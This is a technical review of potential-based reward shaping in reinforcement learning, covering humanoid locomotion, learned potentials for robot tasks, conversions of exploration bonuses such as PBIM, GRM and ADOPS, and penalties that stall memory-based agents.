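*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) reports an early test of potential-based shaping on a complex robot. Most studies of potentials at the time used grid worlds or simple control problems. The simulated humanoid had to run and turn at commanded speeds. Its policy controlled ten leg joints 100 times a second and received 38 noisy measurements, including the joint angles and the body's height, tilt and velocity. Most of the task reward was for matching the commanded speeds, with penalties for jerky movements, high torques and accidents that ended the episode.

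The experiment tested three hints that are common in robotics: keep the torso upright, keep it 0.6 metres above the ground and keep the legs symmetrical. One version rewarded the robot directly for good posture at every step. Another used the hints as potentials, so it rewarded improvements in posture. A third had no hints. Each version had ten runs and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

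Robots trained with potential-based hints, with hints added as direct rewards, and without hints all reached similar task returns within 1,000 updates, or about half an hour of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. Its runs were more consistent, with a final variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for no hints. The robots trained without hints ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of hint corrected this.

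The larger benefit of potential-based shaping was that its weights were easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues trained robots with one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from one tenth to ten times the tuned value. Performance changed much less when the term was a potential than when it was a direct reward. A large direct reward for keeping the torso upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

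However, the shaping reward was not exactly potential-based. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99, but the shaping term used 1, because Jeon and colleagues found that training was otherwise slower and less stable. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video* (2020), which applies potentials to a simpler running task, states the usual requirement that both factors be the same. The difference between the two forms is easy to calculate:

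φ(next) − φ(current) = [0.99 φ(next) − φ(current)] + 0.01 φ(next)

The robot therefore received a proper shaping reward plus 1% of the corresponding direct reward, which probably explains much of the robustness. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct reward for an upright torso was worth up to 50 per step, while perfect tracking of the commanded speeds was worth 15. The potential version at ten times its tuned weight left a permanent reward of at most 0.1 per step. Part of this gap comes from the tuned weights, which were 5 for the direct term and 1 for the potential, but even with equal weights the permanent reward would be a hundred times smaller.

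The instability with the correct discount may be an example of the problem with small steps, since posture changes very little in a hundredth of a second. Jeon and colleagues cite work by Grześ and Kudenko on how the discount affects the size and sign of the shaping reward.

This experiment mainly shows that an imprecise hint does less damage as a potential than as a direct reward. For example, the average body height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the designers' guess of 0.6, and 0.639 metres with potentials. The experiment provides little evidence about potentials that a network can't represent, because the critic received noisy versions of all the measurements that the potentials depended on.

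### Learned potentials for robots

More recent robot studies often learn the potential. *MAPL* (2026) trains a reward model on preferences about several aspects of a robot's movement, then rewards the change in the model's score. With this form of reward, the method outperformed all its competitors on four locomotion tasks. When two competing rewards, one generated by a language model and one learned from preferences about a single criterion, were converted in the same way, training often levelled off early or became unstable.

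*MAPL* attributes the failures to poorly structured scores, but the scale of the reward may also have been wrong, because the researchers kept all other settings the same. A score that stays near 1 and changes by 0.01 per step gives a substantial reward when used directly but a very small one when used for shaping. Unless the weight of each converted reward is retuned, the comparison can't distinguish a bad potential from bad tuning.

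In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), the potential for eight robot-arm tasks is a model's estimate of progress from camera images. The PPO agent receives the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers, and the original reward only indicates success. Observation potentials also preserve the ranking of returns if they are zero at the end of the episode, so the paper is too pessimistic when it says that the guarantee doesn't apply because an image shows only part of the state. If the simulator's state fully determines the image, the 1999 theorem itself applies.

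In practice, the learned score may also fall during a good solution. In a door-closing task, the model's score drops as an expert first moves the arm away, and peaks only when the door closes. Shaping with this score penalises the expert's first moves and offsets the penalty later, which may steer a learner away from those moves if it hasn't yet discovered the later gain.

Shaping has also had clear successes, including the vision-language potentials in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* and the offset potentials that Müller and Kudenko used with DQN. However, Lidayan and colleagues saw no gain from an ordinary state potential in Mountain Car.

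### Turning exploration bonuses into potentials

An exploration bonus can help the agent find a rare reward but distract it afterwards. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* introduces a conversion, called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), that is meant to prevent the distraction while still helping the agent explore. The program gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts everything it has given. It has to enlarge the amount it subtracts to compensate for discounting over the intervening steps.

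Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps. The deduction on the last step is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, the deduction is 1.9, the same as the discounted value of the two bonuses. The total discounted bonus is therefore zero in every episode. PBIM uses the history potential that can express any extra reward, and removes its leftover term by setting the final potential to zero.

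The guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies holds only if a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions, and it does not cover what the agent learns during training. If bonuses are always positive, the last step has a large negative reward, so the agent may learn to avoid places it usually reaches late in an episode. A normalised version reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

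Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method to what they call generalised reward matching (GRM). The program can deduct a bonus at any later time, or in several parts, as long as the parts add up to exactly one full deduction. In the versions they tested, the program deducts each bonus after D steps, or at the end if the episode finishes sooner:

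F′_t = F_t − F_{t−D} / γ^D

The bonus disappears when D = 0, and the method becomes PBIM when D is very large. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM can express every potential-based reward that satisfies their condition for preserving the optimal policy.

They tested these methods in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees at most a 7 × 7 area in front of it, and its network has a recurrent layer. The only task reward is 1 at the goal. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode, with separate counts for an agent with and without the key. The table shows the number of training steps, in millions, before each agent learned the task, and the average length of its episodes afterwards:

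| Reward | Steps, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Episode length | Steps, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | Never | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 | 37.1 | Never | – |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |

The conversion had its intended effect when the bonus was strong. Without conversion, the agent wandered, collecting extra rewards, and took 62 steps to finish. With GRM and a delay of ten steps, it learned about five times faster and finished in 37.6 steps. With normalised PBIM, it also learned quickly but still took 51.2 steps. Normalised PBIM keeps the optimal policies of the original task, so the agent had not yet found one of them. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the long delay hides the deduction, so the agent takes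 longer to stop chasing the bonus.

With the weak bonus, normalised PBIM learned later than the ordinary bonus. The paper attributes this to the agent discovering that the bonus was worthless in the long run before it had fully solved the task. Both explanations are plausible, but together they imply that the same method hid the deduction too well in one setting and not well enough in the other. Measuring when the critic begins to predict the deduction could test this.

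One version with D = 1 learned more slowly than training without a bonus, taking 5.39 million steps with the weak bonus. The results table lists this version as unnormalised, but the discussion describes it as normalised, so the cause is hard to identify. The leftover term can't be the cause, because every version removes it.

The size of the deductions also doesn't seem to explain why unnormalised PBIM failed with the strong bonus. In a full-length episode, a bonus of α on the first step leads to a deduction of about 3.1 in the weak setting, where the agent learned, and only 0.6 in the strong setting, where it did not. The agent without a bonus also failed in the strong setting, so insufficient exploration is a likely cause. But for each scheme, Forbes and colleagues report 16 parallel processes that train the same network, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the results would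 vary across repeated training runs.

Two tests on a cliff-edge grid combined a neural network for the bonus with a table for the agent's values. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, over ten runs, agents without a bonus learned the task, but agents with unnormalised PBIM didn't reach the goal. In the later paper, agents with unnormalised PBIM reached it, but more slowly than plain Q-learning agents. The exploration schedule may have affected the results, because agents reduced their random exploration to its minimum after about 180 episodes in the later test and 2,250 in the first. The table may also have hindered PBIM, because it has one row per position and can't store the bonus accumulated so far, which the final deduction depends on. Testing an agent with this total as an extra input would show whether the missing information was the problem.

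### Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns any reward without deliberate exploration. The agent saw the screen and learned with PPO. Its bonus came from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar images, so it serves as a measure of novelty.

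PBIM never earned any points. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and the bonus used a discount factor of 0.99, so the program may have to multiply an early bonus by more than 10^19 when it later deducts it. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of this size, after which the agent stood still with a probability of almost 1 and stopped exploring. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but the size of the rewards makes it clear that learning stopped because of the deduction that removes the leftover term exactly.

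GRM with D = 1 avoids such large deductions, because it multiplies each bonus by only 1/0.99. It still earned significantly less than the unconverted RND bonus, with ten runs per version of GRM and 20 for RND. Forbes and colleagues found that longer delays were worse and attribute this to the growing deductions. That explains why D = 1 was the best delay, but it did worse than RND probably because the agent loses each bonus one step after receiving it and so has little lasting incentive to explore. Tuning may also have contributed, since Forbes and colleagues chose D from single runs.

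Every agent in the experiment received a bonus, so the results show that potential-based conversion made a useful bonus less effective, but not that the converted bonus was worse than no bonus.

They also tested Behboudian and colleagues' method of gradually removing the advice, here by reducing the weight of the bonus until it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The agent seems to need the bonus throughout training in this game, so the eventual removal that makes the method safe also takes away help the agent still needs.

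### Adjusting the bonus for each action

Forbes and colleagues' alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), keeps the bonus and adjusts it only when it would change which actions the task reward favors. Separate critics estimate the value of the task reward and the value of the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy's average on the task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action below average when both values are counted. If the action is at least as good as average on the task reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action from looking worse than average.

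Suppose the current situation is worth 5 in task reward and 3 in future bonuses, for a total of 8. An action is worth only 4 in task reward, but it gives a bonus of 2 now and leads to future bonuses with a discounted value of 3.6. Its total is 9.6, so the agent would prefer it. ADOPS lowers the immediate bonus to slightly below 0.4, which brings the total just below 8. If the original bonus had been 0.2, the total would have been 7.8 and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

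With ADOPS, the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions, which a potential doesn't allow. Giving the task reward twice is a simple example of a harmless bonus that can't be written in terms of a potential, and Forbes and colleagues use it to prove that their method covers more cases. ADOPS also doesn't require episodes to end.

The guarantee assumes exact values and a learner that settles only on "stable" policies. The stability condition matters because the correction may leave a better action exactly tied with the one the agent already takes. The learner then has to try the better action often enough to discover that the tie disappears once it switches. With learned critics, the correction can also be wrong, especially early in training, so a variant called ADOPES starts with the ordinary bonus and introduces the correction gradually.

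Over 20 runs each, ADOPS and its variants beat the gradual removal of the bonus by a wide statistical margin. ADOPES also beat ordinary RND (p = 0.038), but the evidence is modest because this was one of several comparisons. A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus learned even faster, which suggests that the standard weight was too high. These experiments do not test whether the optimal policy was preserved, because the optimal policy for the whole game is unknown and the agents were probably far from it. They do show that keeping and correcting an exploration bonus can be more useful than forcing its total to zero.

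### Rewards that freeze an agent with memory

Malegaonkar and colleagues showed in August 2026 that a reward can leave the best policy almost unchanged and still stop agents from learning when they need both exploration and memory. The bonuses and penalties were not potential-based, so the experiments don't test shaping with potentials, although they use potentials to define one kind of sparse reward.

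The definition of a potentially sparse reward uses an agent that sees the current observation and the state of a reward machine, and always picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward. A reward is potentially sparse if adding γφ(next) − φ(current) to it, for some potential φ over observations and machine states, makes this agent earn more of the original reward. Otherwise it is potentially dense. In the fully observed corridor, moves in the top two cells give no immediate reward unless they lead through the rewarded exit, so the agent can only guess there. With the optimal values as the potential, it always moves down, so the corridor's reward is potentially sparse.

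If the machine is perfect, the available potentials include the optimal value function, so a reward is potentially dense exactly when choosing the best immediate reward is already optimal. The definition identifies tasks where some potential could help a one-step planner, but it doesn't provide a way to find that potential or to determine whether a network would learn from it.

Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents with five kinds of neural memory and one kind of agent without memory, using PPO and ten runs per setting. In MysteryPath, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends it back, so it has to try squares and remember which were safe. E3B, an exploration bonus, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. The table gives success rates for two widely different memory networks and for the agent without memory. The penalty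 is 1/128 for each step off the path, and the distractor is a tiny reward for returning to squares the agent already knows:

| Reward | GRU memory | GatedDeltaNet memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Goal and E3B | 18% | 63% | 0% |
| Goal and penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Goal, penalty and E3B | 17% | 58% | 0% |
| Goal and distractor | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Goal, distractor and E3B | 18% | 62% | 0% |

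The penalty stopped every agent from reaching the goal. For most of training, the typical agent stayed on squares it knew to be safe until the 128 steps ran out. Ignoring discounting, an agent that steps off the path 20 times per episode must reach the goal in more than 16% of episodes to do better than standing still. An untrained agent reaches it less often than that, so it learns to stay on safe squares before it learns to remember the path.

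Malegaonkar and colleagues say that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because the agent can avoid falling. This is true for an agent that knows the path, but one that has to discover it can't avoid every fall, so the penalty may change which squares are worth testing. Still, the penalty for ten falls is only 0.08, compared with a reward of 1 for the goal, so giving up is far from optimal. Adding a bonus restored the success rates, so the failure comes from exploration, not from network size or training length. A second bonus, NovelD, also worked, even though it averaged only about 0.3 times the penalty per step.

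The same penalty did not stop learning in a task where the agent has to look at an object and later choose the matching corridor. E3B helped there too, raising the GRU agent from 50% (chance) to 92%. In a third task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols and exploration could not reveal anything new, neither bonus made a substantial difference. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain this by a theorem that immediate rewards are enough when the reward is potentially dense and every machine that reproduces it is perfect. However, they tested one version that rewarded each correct symbol and another that gave a reward only at the end, and they note that the two differ in potential sparsity. The bonuses had little effect in both, so the theorem explains at most part of the result.

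The theorem also concerns planning with a perfect machine, while the networks have to learn what to remember. Two of the five memory networks almost never repeated the whole sequence under either reward. In MysteryPath, E3B raised one agent's success rate by 46 percentage points and another's by only 4, with the same kind of bonus. The benefit of a potential that leads an agent to useful observations could also depend on the memory network. Testing this would require the same comparison across memory networks with a reward that is actually potential-based.
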